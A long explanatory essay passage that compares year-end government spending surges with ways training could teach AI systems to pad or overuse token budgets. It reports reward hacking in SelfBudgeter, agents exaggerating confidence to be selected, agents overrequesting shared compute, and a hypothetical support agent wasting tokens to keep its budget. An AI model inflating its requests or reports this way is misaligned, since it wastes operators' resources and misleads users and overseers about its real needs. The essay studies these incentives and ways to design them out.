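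The fall was larger than the rise, so hospitals using up what they bought in September can't explain all of it. Balakrishnan and colleagues think managers also held back some of the new year's money for emergencies, then spent more of it as the year went on and there was less time for something to go wrong.

The September purchases were mostly drugs and equipment that the hospitals would have had to buy anyway, and Balakrishnan did not consider them wasteful. However, the study did not measure whether the uneven spending made the hospitals less efficient, and stored drugs can expire. Siemroth repeats a story about a stockpile that is harder to defend, in which a military officer's superiors ordered a train wagon's worth of toilet paper at the end of the year.

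A hospital that stocks up at the end of the year can, in effect, carry money over without anyone's permission. Stocking up also protects it from ratcheting, because a hospital that buys October's drugs in September has spent its whole budget and gives head office no sign that it had money to spare. This costs much less than protecting the budget by buying things nobody needs. A study could therefore find no year-end waste and still miss offices that timed their purchases to show a fully spent budget.

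### December in other countries

People in Austria and Germany call the same surge December fever. Christl and Köppl-Turyna (2017), in *December fever rages*, found that the Austrian government paid out about 17% more in December than in an average month. American agencies spent 2.18 times as much in the last month of the fiscal year as in an average earlier month, but that figure covers only contracts, which were about 15% of federal spending in 2009, while Austria's covers all state spending. If 15% of a budget more than doubles in the last month and the rest doesn't change, the total rises by about 18%. The two surges could therefore be similar in size if Austria spends a similar share on contracts.

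Calendar effects such as Christmas could explain a rise in spending in December. To avoid this problem, Eichenauer compared payments to World Bank funds from 2002 to 2013 by 27 rich countries whose financial years end at different times. Payments rose at the end of each donor's own financial year, whether the comparison used the last weeks, month or quarter. Egypt shows a similar pattern. Its financial year ends in June, and spending in that month is more than double the monthly average for the rest of the year, according to *Do governments go Christmas shopping?*, an article from the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development.

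Eichenauer warns that these payments are an unusual kind of spending. The donor's finance ministry records the money as spent once it reaches a World Bank fund, but the fund can hold it for years before paying for a project. Donors can therefore avoid losing money at the end of the year without rushing any project, much as the hospitals did with drugs. The payments are good evidence that deadlines affect when governments move money, but not that governments waste it.

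### What a surge can prove

The usual explanations for a year-end spending surge are that officials lose unspent money and fear a smaller budget. Eichenauer points out that neither gives them a reason to wait until the last week, so something else must delay the spending.

Late budgets explain a little of the year-end surge in spending. Liebman and Mahoney found that when Congress approved the budget ten weeks late, which was about average, the last month's share of spending rose by 1 percentage point. That share was around 15%, compared with about 8% if spending were steady, so most of the surge has some other cause. Uncertain revenue can also push spending towards the end of the year. In Estonia, according to the EBRD, the government tends to delay military and investment spending until it is more sure of its revenue.

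Liebman and Mahoney favour their one-year model's explanation that agencies save for emergencies and then spend whatever is left. The economist Stuart Baumann argues instead that officials procrastinate, because finding good projects takes effort all year but parliament checks the results only at the end.

These two explanations lead to different predictions. If agencies are saving for emergencies, those with the least predictable needs should have the largest surges. Eichenauer reports that Baumann found the reverse in monthly records from Northern Irish departments. Eichenauer's own comparison of donors did not clearly support either explanation, but it showed much smaller surges in countries with more effective bureaucracies. Eichenauer suggests that the other countries may simply plan badly because they lack trained staff or good accounting systems.

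Liebman and Mahoney tested one version of the procrastination argument, that the least competent purchasing offices may also be the slowest, so that bad projects pile up in September whatever the budget rules. They compared early and late projects from the same office. With every project counted equally, the late ones scored about 0.8 points lower on the ten-point scale. This makes it unlikely that a few bad offices explain the low ratings, but the comparison covers only 275 projects, and the result would be the same if every office procrastinated.

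Saving explains the hospital records better than delay does. Hospitals can postpone buying a scanner, but they need drugs every week. If they buy far fewer drugs in October while treating a normal number of patients, they must be using up stock.

None of these studies isolates the effect of fearing a smaller budget. To do that, researchers would have to check whether offices spend more late in the year when their funders take back more of their unspent money. Lee and Plummer measured how budgets responded to underspending, and Liebman and Mahoney measured late spending, but the two pairs studied different public bodies.

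### The Justice Department's savings

If the surge happens because unspent money lapses, an agency that can keep its money should have a smaller surge. In 1992 the US Department of Justice gained permission to carry over up to 4% of its annual revenue and use it within five years for computing and similar projects. The table, based on Liebman and Mahoney's 2013 working paper, gives the share of annual contract spending that fell in the last week of the year.

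| | Computing | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | 3.4% | 9.3% |
| Other agencies | 12.1% | 8.5% |

The department rushed its other purchases about as much as everyone else did, so its staff were not simply better organised. But the records begin long after the rule changed in 1992, so they can't show whether the department's surge in computing purchases shrank at that point.

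The comparison is also evidence that fear of a budget cut was not the main cause of the computing surge. Permission to carry money over does not reassure an official who thinks that low spending will lead to a smaller budget, so the surge should have continued if that fear had been its main cause. The fear may still have mattered elsewhere, particularly where superiors watch each unit's total spending more closely than Congress watches one department's computing.

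The evidence on quality is much weaker. The Justice Department had only 15 projects in the ratings data and began just one of them in the last week of the fiscal year. That project received the department's highest rating. The contrast with other agencies is statistically significant in some of Liebman and Mahoney's regressions, but it still depends on a single project.

### How much carry-over could save

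To estimate what carry-over might be worth to other agencies, Liebman and Mahoney simulated an agency whose spending depends on how quickly extra spending loses value within a month and how much the agency's needs vary from month to month. They chose the values for these two unknowns that best reproduced the observed surge in spending and fall in ratings, then let the agency keep its unspent money. Congress could then cut the simulated agency's budget by about 13% without reducing the value of what it did. In the published paper, the net gain is 13.4% of the original spending, or 16.0% under an alternative model. The working paper's summary gives a gain of up to 13%.

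Taken at face value, this would have been worth about $70 billion on the $538 billion that the government spent on contracts in 2009. But the simulation attributes the whole surge to unpredictable needs, which must be very unpredictable to produce it. The fitted values imply that in about one month in six, an agency with free access to money would want to spend at least 77% more than in a typical month. Baumann objected that the assumed uncertainty was more than ten times the error in professional forecasts of figures such as unemployment. That comparison is a little unfair, since one agency's needs are surely harder to predict than a national average. Eichenauer adds that cautious agencies might build up the same reserves even if their needs were less uncertain.

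Carry-over would save less if agencies procrastinate or already stockpile, and procrastinators might even do worse without a deadline. Liebman and Mahoney acknowledge that their simulation allows for neither habit, although they found relatively little late spending on the goods easiest to put to another use.

Limited forms of carry-over did surprisingly well in the simulation. Giving agencies one extra month to spend leftover money achieved 41% of the full gain, and giving them four months achieved 90%. A two-year budget achieved 64% (70% in the working paper). The last purchases of the year are worth so little that an agency gains a lot by avoiding even some of them.

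### Whether agencies can trust the offer

An agency has no reason to save if its funder will cut the next budget by the amount saved, but it doesn't need to be certain of keeping the money. In Liebman and Mahoney's simulation, a 25% chance that Congress would leave the savings alone secured more than half of the gain, because an agency would rather risk losing the money than spend it on something nearly worthless.

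Politicians have reasons to take the carried-over money, however. The Justice Department carried over $1.8 billion between 1994 and 2006, and in 2008 Senator Tom Coburn criticised it for keeping "unneeded and unspent money" instead of returning it to taxpayers. Liebman and Mahoney suggest leaving the carried amounts out of the standard budget tables, so that Congress is less likely to notice them. This might protect the savings, but it would make it harder for elected politicians to see how much money an agency has. Chicago Booth's *A simple way to reduce wasteful government spending* also mentions that the policy risks weakening congressional control.

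Governments that have tried carry-over have had mixed results. Eichenauer, citing Baumann and a 2009 study by Crawford and colleagues, reports that it brought no sizeable fall in year-end spending surges in Britain. Baumann took this as evidence for procrastination, but the surges would also persist if departments expected the Treasury to take their savings. In Sweden, Dietrichson and Ellegård found larger budget surpluses in municipalities with carry-over. Those municipalities could also make their departments carry deficits forward, so the prospect of repaying an overspend may have contributed as much to the surpluses as being allowed to keep savings.

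### Keeping only part of the money

Many carry-over rules have a ceiling. Canada lets federal agencies carry over up to 5% of their budgets, and Christl and Köppl-Turyna proposed a limit of 3% for Austria. An agency with 10% left over would still have an incentive to spend the amount above the ceiling before the deadline.

Siemroth proposes letting agencies keep a share of what they save. Suppose a department receives 100 a year and needs only 60 this year. Next year it will need either 60 or 120, with equal probability. It values each unit spent on needs at 1 and each unit spent on luxuries at 0.1. If it can keep all its savings, it saves 20 to cover the larger need and spends the other 20 on luxuries, because any further savings would also go to luxuries next year. If it can keep only half, it has to save all 40 to have the same 20 next year, so it buys no luxuries this year and the funder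 gets 20 back.

The partial rule fails if the department values luxuries too highly. If it values them at 0.4, it spends all 40 now, because each unit it saves is worth only 0.35 next year. With full carry-over it would have saved 20. Siemroth finds that a partial rule can be best when agencies gain little from misusing money and when both audits and the money itself are expensive for the funder. In the German article *Dezemberfieber senken*, Siemroth (2022) suggests using the money agencies can't keep to support underfunded areas.

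Liebman and Mahoney conclude that sharing savings is never the best policy, since an agency that keeps only part of what it saves will still make some purchases that aren't worth their cost. Their disagreement with Siemroth probably comes partly from the number of years each model covers. Their model has no final year, so money that an agency doesn't need next year may be useful the year after. Siemroth's model ends after two years, which leaves fewer uses for a large reserve. Real agencies last longer than two years, but an official who expects to change jobs or to lose the reserve to politicians may plan only a year ahead.

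Carry-over should also change where auditors look. When unspent money lapses, Siemroth finds that auditors should check only high spending. With full carry-over, the department in the example spends 80 whether it needs 60 or 80, and spends 100 only if it needs to. Auditors should therefore concentrate on spending around 80 and might ignore departments that have used their whole budget.

Khalil, Kim and Lawarrée (2019) also give an argument for letting budgets lapse. *Use it or lose it* models officials who care about their agency's work. These officials have an incentive to keep costs down so that they can provide more before the budget expires, and the incentive is stronger for those who care more. A strict deadline can then be the best rule when officials are well matched to the agency's mission or when the budget is large. However, Siemroth notes that agencies in this model always spend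 everything, so it wasn't designed to show how a funder could reduce year-end waste.

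## When training teaches an AI system to inflate or overuse its budget

Reinforcement learning makes an AI system more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward. A system trained this way could come to waste tokens much as an office wastes money in September, even if nobody had told it how its budget works. Training can produce a ratchet effect of this kind only if three conditions hold:

- The system's later budget depends on how much it uses now.
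- A larger budget brings it more reward later.
- Training gives the present action credit for that later reward.

An operator can easily make a budget depend on past use, and a larger budget often helps. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) reports that language-model agents trained to work within stated limits on tokens, tool calls or steps solved more tasks when the limits were looser, though the gains levelled off once a limit was generous. Beyond that point an agent has no reason to protect its budget, like a department that will never need its full allocation. It is harder to establish whether training gives credit to the earlier use that secured a larger budget.

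### Where the episode ends

Suppose a model answers two questions, and its token limit on the second equals the number of tokens it used on the first. It needs 6,000 tokens to answer the first correctly. On the second, it has a 50% chance of success with a limit of 6,000 and an 80% chance with a limit of 10,000. Each correct answer adds 1 to its reward, and adding 4,000 useless tokens subtracts 0.05. Its average total reward is 1.5 if it stops at 6,000 tokens on the first question and 1.75 if it pads that answer to 10,000.

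If both questions belong to one episode, training adds their rewards and favours the padded answer. If the episode ends after the first question, training favours the short answer, which earns a reward of 1 rather than 0.95. The padded answer still loosens the next limit, but training credits that benefit to whatever the model does on the second question. Ending the episode there has the same effect as a manager giving no weight to next year.

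Much language model training has a boundary of this kind. *Poly-EPO* (2026) describes a common objective for problems with checkable answers, the average reward for one answer to one prompt. Each episode contains only one answer, so the model has no later budget to protect.

For agents that work through long tasks, however, *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) describes training in which the reward comes at the end of the episode and the discount factor is usually 1, so the final result counts in full for even the earliest action. If an operator renewed such an agent's token budget several times during a task, each time based on its use so far, the episode boundary would not protect against the ratchet effect.

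An agent can see the later effects of its actions without being credited for them in training. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) describes a system that learns to manage an agent's memory from one task to the next. Training credits each change to the memory with the reward from the current task only, even if the change proves useful later. Showing the system the size of its memory in later tasks can help it make better decisions in those tasks, but the earlier changes still get no credit for their later effects.

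Some researchers deliberately extend credit across episodes. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) trains an agent on a series of attempts and credits its early actions with rewards from later attempts, so that it explores first and then uses what it finds. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026), the agent also keeps the full record of its earlier attempts at a task. If an operator based each attempt's token limit on the previous attempt's use, an agent with both features could gain by using more tokens to raise its next limit, and its record would show how its use affected the limit.

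*MAGE* (2026) rewards each attempt for its improvement over the previous one. Each score becomes the baseline for the next attempt, so this is a ratcheted target with λ at 1. Suppose there are two attempts and training gives the second reward 0.9 of the weight of the first. An extra point on the first attempt raises the first reward by 1 and lowers the second by 1, which counts as 0.9, so the net gain is only 0.1, as in Weitzman's formula. The agent wouldn't gain by failing on purpose, but it would have little reason to do well on the first attempt. That may be acceptable when the first attempt is for exploring.

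Engineers can also be mistaken about where an episode ends. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith uses "incentivized episode" for the period over which training actively pushes a model to optimise, and warns that this period may differ from what people intuitively call an episode. Engineers may have to find out how long it is by giving the model a chance to sacrifice reward now for reward later and seeing whether it learns to do so.

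### Incentives that stay hidden

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, devised the first published tests of this kind. They were concerned about systems such as news recommenders, which engineers may judge by how well they predict users' clicks. A recommender can score better by making better predictions, or by changing its users until they are easier to predict.

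In their terms, an incentive is present if the behaviour would improve the system's score. It is revealed if a system with ample capacity and training would learn the behaviour more often than by chance, and hidden if it wouldn't. A system may still fail to pursue a revealed incentive because the behaviour is hard to learn or because of bad luck. A budget that follows use can therefore create an incentive to waste tokens, while the training method determines whether that incentive stays hidden. The warehouse workers also faced an incentive that was present, and they mostly missed it.

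One of the tests is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move, which it can't see. The rewards are:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, whatever the learner does then. The learner gains by cooperating if it gives the next reward more than half the weight of the current one. Wasting tokens to protect a later budget is the same kind of trade. Krueger and colleagues gave later rewards no weight, so their myopic learner should always defect. It fails the test if it mostly cooperates.

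The other test involves only predictions. The learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best guess for both is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one, the other will be exactly zero next time. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the average squared error now and removes the other number's variance from the next error. A learner fails to the extent that it increases its current error to reduce the next one.

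Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. After a set number of steps, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each learner was still myopic and was scored only on its last step before the copying. Even so, the learners often failed when populations were large and copying was frequent.

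Selection revealed the incentive because the learners' past moves affected their scores. A learner that cooperates now has probably been cooperating for a while, so it already benefits from its earlier cooperation. Steady cooperators earn 0 a step and steady defectors earn −0.5, while a cooperator that switches to defecting earns 0.5 only once. Copying the best scorers can therefore spread cooperation even if the copying happens after every step. Cooperation also appeared when Krueger and colleagues replaced the copying with a second learning process that maximised total reward over several steps, but not when that process maximised reward over only one step.

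Developers who train several versions of a model and keep the best one might choose a wasteful version, even if every training episode covered a single task. This could happen if they compared the versions over a series of tasks and based each budget on how much the model used in the previous task.

The incentive can also show in a learner's behavior without any selection. Q-learning, a method that estimates how much reward each action brings, failed the prisoner's dilemma test in 10 of 30 runs, although it gave no weight to future rewards. The learner usually repeated its last move, so its estimate for cooperating came mainly from steps that followed cooperation. The learners that failed kept cooperating most of the time, even in much longer runs. But they failed only from a particular starting point, which included an invented memory of a bad result from defecting, and without it the learner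 always defected.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated learners among copies of the environment. A learner that cooperated then lost reward itself, while the benefit went to whichever rival arrived next. This cut failures almost to the ordinary level in both tests, and Q-learning passed every time. The remedy was less effective in small populations with very frequent copying. With ten learners and copying after every step, up to 20% of moves were still cooperative.

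An operator could apply the same idea to token budgets by basing each system's budget on a different system's past use. A system that wasted tokens would then raise another system's budget instead of its own.

Rotation failed in a more complicated experiment, which simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Readers grew more interested in whatever topic the recommender put at the top, and their loyalty depended on how much that topic interested them. Population-based training of 20 recommenders raised accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. The mix of readers changed sooner too, and usually ended up as a single type. At accuracies below 60%, population-based training was accompanied by less change than ordinary training, so only fairly strong recommenders seem to have exploited the incentive.

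Rotating the recommenders had no significant effect on these changes, and it slowed learning when there was no selection. Krueger and colleagues think the method was unsuitable because the copies of the news service grew different over time, so the best recommendations in one could be wrong in another. Basing budgets on other systems' use could have the same problem if the systems do different kinds of work.

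More recent work also finds that the form of the reward affects how far ahead a system plans. In *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), training on the final outcome produced behaviour closest to that of an ideal planner, while training on immediate progress produced behaviour closest to a rule that looks one step ahead. *MONA* (2025) uses short-sighted training to guard against reward hacking, in which a system earns reward in ways its designers didn't intend. The system learns only from immediate reward, while an overseer who looks ahead decides which steps to approve. This should also keep the system from learning to protect a later budget, unless the overseer approves of that.

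### A model that pads its own budget

A model can learn to pad a budget even if it never receives another one. In *SelfBudgeter*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained models to state how many tokens they would need for a mathematics problem and then answer it. A user could use the declared budget to decide whether to wait. The reward was meant to make the answers short and the declarations accurate, but a model could also increase its reward by padding.

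For a correct answer of length ℓ, a declared budget b and a tolerance α, the model earns

- 0.5 if ℓ differs from b by more than αb
- 0.5 + 0.25 × [1 + cos(π|ℓ − (1 − α)b| / 2αb)] otherwise.

It loses 0.4 if the declared budget exceeds the length of the original model's answer to the same question. This cap applies only if that answer was correct.

With a tolerance below 1, the reward is highest when the answer is shorter than the declared budget by the full tolerance. Li and colleagues wanted this to encourage short answers, but a model can get the same reward by keeping its answer the same length and declaring a larger budget. Suppose a correct answer takes 1,000 tokens and the tolerance is 0.5. Accurately declaring 1,000 earns 0.75, while declaring 2,000 earns 1.0 because the answer is then half the declared budget. If the cap were below 2,000, the same declaration would earn only 0.6.

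The cap often leaves room for this much padding. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the smaller of the two original models used 2,865 tokens on average, while its trained version used 1,232. The trained model could therefore declare twice the length of an average answer and still stay below an average cap. The hardest questions, which the original model often got wrong, usually had no cap.

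Li and colleagues saw the padding appear during training. With a fixed, fairly loose tolerance, the model first learned to match its declaration to its answer and later began to inflate the declaration, which they call reward hacking. To counter this, they reduced the tolerance steadily from 6.0 at the start of training to 0.1 at the end. The table shows what a correct 1,000-token answer earns at three tolerances if every declaration is within the cap.

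| Tolerance | Declare 1,000 | Declare 1,111 | Declare 1,500 | Declare 2,000 | Declare 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At the start, padding is safe but adds very little reward. By the end, the declaration with the highest reward is only 11% above the true length, and a larger exaggeration receives less reward than an accurate declaration. The remedy limits the reward from padding, but an accurate declaration still receives only 0.75 at every tolerance.

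Starting with a tight tolerance would limit padding sooner, but it lowered accuracy. With the tolerance fixed at 0.2, the smaller model answered 79.9% of the GSM8K problems correctly, compared with 84.1% under the shrinking tolerance. On AIME 2025, a much harder competition, it scored 10.0% instead of 21.1%. Li and colleagues' explanation is that under a tight tolerance the declaration quickly settles at the answer's length, before the model has learned how many tokens a problem needs.

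Giving the highest reward when the answer's length matches the declared length would remove the incentive to pad, as Weitzman's three rates do when a manager knows what the factory can produce. But the model would no longer gain by using less than it had declared.

For wrong answers, the formula instead rewards running longer than the declared budget, to encourage more thorough reasoning. At a tolerance of 0.5, a wrong answer of 1,500 tokens earns −0.25 if the model declared 1,500 tokens and 0 if it declared 1,000. A model could therefore increase its reward by declaring too large a budget for questions it usually gets right and too small a budget for questions it usually gets wrong.

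This is padding within one episode, not a ratchet effect. The model declares a budget, answers and receives its reward. Its declaration can't loosen a later cap, because Li and colleagues calculated the caps before this stage of training. The padding needn't waste tokens, since the answer can be just as short. It can still harm users, who may give up on an answer that would have arrived in half the stated time.

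### Training under budgets that change

*BudgetThinker* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method in which a model receives a token limit and regular reminders of how many tokens are left. The limit falls from 6,000 tokens to 4,000, 3,000 and then 2,000, and in a last stage it varies at random among these values. The schedule is fixed in advance, so using more tokens now can't loosen a later limit.

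However, BudgetThinker's reward encourages a model to use its whole limit. A correct answer earns 0.7, plus up to 0.15 for length, with the full 0.15 given when the answer uses exactly the whole limit. When the limit is 6,000 tokens, a 1,000-token answer earns about 0.05 of the 0.15, and a 6,000-token answer earns all of it. If the 1,000-token answer was already correct and complete, the model can still increase its reward by adding 5,000 tokens of filler. This resembles a lapsing budget with a small bonus for spending everything.

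Wen and colleagues tried to prevent padding earlier, when the model learned from worked examples. They set the limit for each example by rounding the answer's length up to the next multiple of 50, so that most answers ended a little before the limit. But these examples never leave more than 49 tokens unused, so they can't teach a model to stop thousands of tokens early. Wen and colleagues consider the trained model's full use of its limit a strength. The trained model was also more accurate than the original on two of the three mathematics tests, so some of the extra tokens may have been useful.

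None of the rewards that Lamb and colleagues compared gives a bonus for using up the limit, but their agents generally took more steps and wrote more tokens when the limit was looser. They also solved more tasks when they used more. Higher use under a larger budget therefore isn't enough to show overconsumption, just as a surge of spending in September doesn't prove that an agency wasted the money.

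In two of these rewards, the penalty for exceeding a limit is larger the more often the agent has overspent at that limit. Heavy use therefore leads to harsher terms later, the opposite of what happens when a funder ratchets a spending budget. The limits are random and don't depend on the agent's past use.

In *One Policy, Any Budget*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) used a method called AnySearch to train models to answer questions with a limited number of web-style searches of a document collection. Part of the reward for a correct answer depends on the share of the limit left unused. Two searches leave 60% of a limit of five unused but only 33% of a limit of three, so a looser limit can bring more reward for the same work.

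AnySearch first lowers the model's limit from five searches to one. After that, the training program chooses limits at random but favours those at which the model has recently been least accurate. A model that failed on purpose whenever it had five searches would therefore get five searches more often, much as a manager can get an easier target by hiding what a factory can do. But training credits each attempt only with the reward for that question, so it would discourage deliberate failure.

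*HMPO* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a method for shortening a model's reasoning, comes closer to a budget that follows use. The model attempts each question ten times, and the budget is set at the median length of the correct attempts. A correct attempt below the median earns a reward between 0.8 and 1, and any other attempt earns nothing. The budget shrinks as the model's answers get shorter.

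Suppose five correct attempts are 2,000, 3,000, 4,000, 5,000 and 6,000 tokens long. The budget is 4,000, so the two shortest get a reward of 1 and the others get nothing. If the 3,000-token attempt had run to 4,500, the budget would have risen to 4,500 and the 4,000-token attempt would have got 0.97. The lengthened attempt would have got nothing, and training would have made answers like it less likely. Similarly, a worker who slows down to keep colleagues' targets low loses the bonus.

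The model also would not gain if all its attempts became longer together. If every attempt doubled in length, the budget would double too, and each reward would stay the same. The next question's budget comes from a new set of attempts, and training never credits the earlier attempts for later rewards they might help bring about.

In one set of training runs, the answers shrank from about 16,000 tokens to 4,000, while a fixed budget of 12,000 left them at about 14,000. The budget could also become too tight. On AIME 2025, accuracy was nearly unchanged after 16 rounds of training but dropped sharply after 20, as the model began to leave out necessary reasoning. Zheng and colleagues therefore stopped training early. Their chosen version of the smallest model used 46% fewer tokens than the original across five tests, with almost the same average accuracy.

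RCR-Router (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) divides a task among several language-model agents with roles such as planner and searcher. An allocator sets how much shared information each agent may read, choosing between 512 and 4,096 tokens. Its choice can depend on the agent's recent token use, as well as its role and the stage of the task. The allocator could therefore learn to give heavy users more, but it could equally learn to give them less.

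Liu and colleagues train the allocator on the score for the whole task, minus penalties for tokens and delay. Because the allocator chooses the budgets itself, it has no need to increase an agent's use now to justify a larger budget later, and wasted tokens lower its reward. On a question-answering test, replacing the learned budgets with a uniform one raised token use from 3,630 to 3,920 and lowered the score from 83.6 to 79.4 out of 100.

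The agents themselves are off-the-shelf models that receive no further training in this system, so training cannot teach them to use more tokens to get a larger allowance. That could change if developers trained them on the final score of tasks with several rounds. Suppose the allocator had learned to favour heavy users, and a planner that wrote needlessly long messages in one round received more information in the next. If the extra information improved the result, training would reward the long messages too, and all three conditions would hold within one episode. Without such training, an agent would have to work out the advantage for itself, for example by reasoning about a rule someone had told it.

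## Tests of language-model agents that request or share resources

An agent could also learn to protect its budget by reading the rule that sets it. Suppose a company runs an agent that fixes customers' software problems, and its instructions include the rule that tomorrow's token budget will equal today's use. The agent keeps notes from one day to the next. Today's problems are easy, and it has used only 60,000 of its 100,000 tokens. If it expects harder problems tomorrow, it may infer that wasting the other 40,000 now will help it solve them by keeping its budget at 100,000.

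Ending each training episode after one task gives less protection against this. Such training never rewards an agent for securing a later budget, but an instruction to do good work all week can still give it a reason to try. The agent might waste the tokens for the customers' sake, but the company would still pay for them. It could instead tell the company that today was unusually easy.

No published experiment appears to make a language model's next allowance depend on its past spending. Researchers have run budget-reporting and ratchet experiments with people, but apparently not with language models. The nearest tests involve agents that compete for a shared resource, submit reports that determine who gets it, or forecast their own costs.

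### Competing for computing power

In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had five agents share a server for five rounds. The agents produced images, text, video, code and speech, and more computing power improved their work. The server could supply 20 TFLOPS (trillion calculations per second) per round, and each agent could request between 2 and 8. If the total requested exceeded 20, the server multiplied each request by (20/total)².

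If every agent asks for 4, each gets 4. If they all ask for 8, each gets only 2 and half of the server's capacity goes unused. Yet an agent gets the most computing power by asking for 8, whatever the others do. When the others ask for 4, an agent that asks for 8 gets 5.6 and leaves each of them with 2.8. When the others ask for 8, an agent that asks for 4 gets only 1.2.

One prompt told the agents to put the quality of their own work first and avoiding cuts second. Another reversed the order, and a third gave both goals without ranking them. Under all three prompts, the average request was above 4, so together the agents asked for more than the server could supply. The excess was smaller when the prompt put avoiding cuts first or didn't rank the goals. Some agents kept their requests high even though they received a report on the cuts after each round.

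These agents overused a shared resource without padding their requests. Extra computing power always improved their work, so they had no fixed need that they could exaggerate. The server also had the same capacity in every round, so a large request couldn't secure a larger budget later.

Agents can also underuse shared resources. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), each agent decided at every step whether to send a job to one of two services or wait. Groups used too little of the available capacity even when they shared evidence that it had grown. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) studies a similar game in which agents can't communicate and don't know one another's strategies. These agents may together request too much because they can't tell what the others will do, so demand above capacity is weak evidence that they are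 trying to gain at others' expense.

Another experiment by Huang and colleagues comes closer to the reasoning needed to protect a budget. Three agents competed for cheap hours on graphics processors, and an agent that had just finished a task could move a rival up the queue. One agent worked out that if it promoted agent C, the two of them could use all the remaining cheap hours and leave none for agent B. It also called the move a "use it or lose it" tool, because the chance to use it would soon pass. These excerpts show that a language model can read a set of rules and plan several steps ahead to secure a resource, but Huang and colleagues chose them as illustrations, so they don't show how often agents reason this way.

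Weaker models may miss such opportunities. In a simulated warehouse, a packing agent lost points whenever it had nothing to pack, and it could avoid this by taking over the job of the agent that fetched the goods. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in nine of ten runs, and GPT-4o mini never did. Both are far less capable than the best models of late 2026, so a test in which an old model failed to exploit a budget rule would be weak evidence about current ones.

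### Exaggerating to be selected

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the test most like a padded budget request. Six agents each proposed material in answer to a query and reported how confident they were that it was relevant. A coordinator gave its limited attention to the two that reported the highest confidence. As in a budget request, each agent knew something the coordinator didn't and could gain by exaggerating.

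The researchers fixed each agent's answer and first confidence report, then asked the same model to report its confidence again under various payoff rules. They also needed a neutral version, in which nothing depended on the new report, because a model may change its report just from being asked twice.

When selection brought a benefit, agents reported confidence that averaged 21.8 percentage points higher than in the neutral version. Of the agents that could get themselves selected by exaggerating, 95.8% did.

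Zhou and colleagues then added a reward for accuracy, which reduced the average increase to 0.070, but 51.6% of the agents still exaggerated enough to be selected. The reward falls by the square of the exaggeration, so small lies reduce it very little. Suppose an agent believes its answer has a 60% chance of being relevant and needs to report 65% to be selected. If accuracy and selection are measured in the same units, the lie lowers its accuracy reward by an average of 0.05², or 0.0025, so the agent gains by lying if selection is worth more than that. A heavier penalty would discourage larger lies, but an agent just below the cutoff could still gain from a small one.

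Their proposed remedy adapts the Groves mechanism. It cancels the benefit of being selected, charges each agent for the value of whatever it displaces, and rewards accurate reports and useful answers. To calculate the rewards, the coordinator audits a random sample of answers, including some it didn't select. If it audits one answer in ten, each audited result counts ten times as much. Auditing less often therefore leaves the average reward unchanged but makes individual rewards vary more.

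For the next test, the researchers gave the agents a tool that calculated the expected payoff of each possible report. The agents still chose what to report.

| Payoff rule, with the tool | Average gap between report and own estimate | Exaggerated enough to be selected |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for accuracy only | 0.325 | 75.3% |
| Also cancels the benefit of selection | 0.007 | 2.1% |
| Also charges for displaced answers | 0.014 | 0.8% |

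All three rules used audits, so the large fall in exaggeration came from changing what the agents could gain. The tool seems to have encouraged exaggeration where agents could still gain from it, since only 51.6% had crossed the cutoff without the tool. The warehouse workers in Abeler's study similarly held back more when the researchers made the incentive easier to see.

Zhou and colleagues prove that an agent does best by reporting honestly under their full mechanism, but the proof assumes that the agent cares only about the current round. If a report in one round could raise the agent's budget in a later one, the agent would have another reason to exaggerate, which the mechanism doesn't offset.

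### Bidding now for better terms later

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, tested Gemini Pro agents in a Kelly mechanism, where each agent submits a bid, pays it, and receives a share of the resource equal to its share of the total bids. An agent that pads its request therefore pays more, whereas padding is free in some budget systems.

Suppose two agents each value the whole resource at 2. If both bid 0.5, each gets half, worth 1, and is left with 0.5 after paying. Neither can do better by changing its own bid, so this is a Nash equilibrium. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but is left with 0.9. But either could raise its bid to about 0.35 and earn 1.2 that round, leaving the other with less.

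Agents prompted to maximise their payoff for the current round alone settled at the Nash equilibrium. Others were prompted to maximise their total payoff over ten rounds, told that lower bids would benefit everyone, and advised to match low bids and punish high ones. These agents learned to keep their bids low.

In one game, an agent decided to keep bidding 0.1 after its rival had bid 0.2. If the rival bid 0.2 again, the agent would earn 0.57 that round instead of the 0.94 it could earn by bidding 0.43. It was giving up immediate profit to encourage its rival to bid lower. A department that wastes money to protect its budget also accepts a cost now for better terms later. However, the prompt had suggested this strategy, so the result doesn't show that the agent would have found it on its own.

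Yao and colleagues also gave agents a goal covering several rounds but left out the strategic advice. These agents changed their behaviour only slowly. When the prompt didn't give the number of rounds, they seemed to switch at random between short-term and long-term play. Agents in the cooperative games gave less weight to the group's total payoff as the last round approached. An agent that wastes tokens to protect its budget should likewise stop doing so once it has no later tasks, which would help researchers recognise the behaviour.

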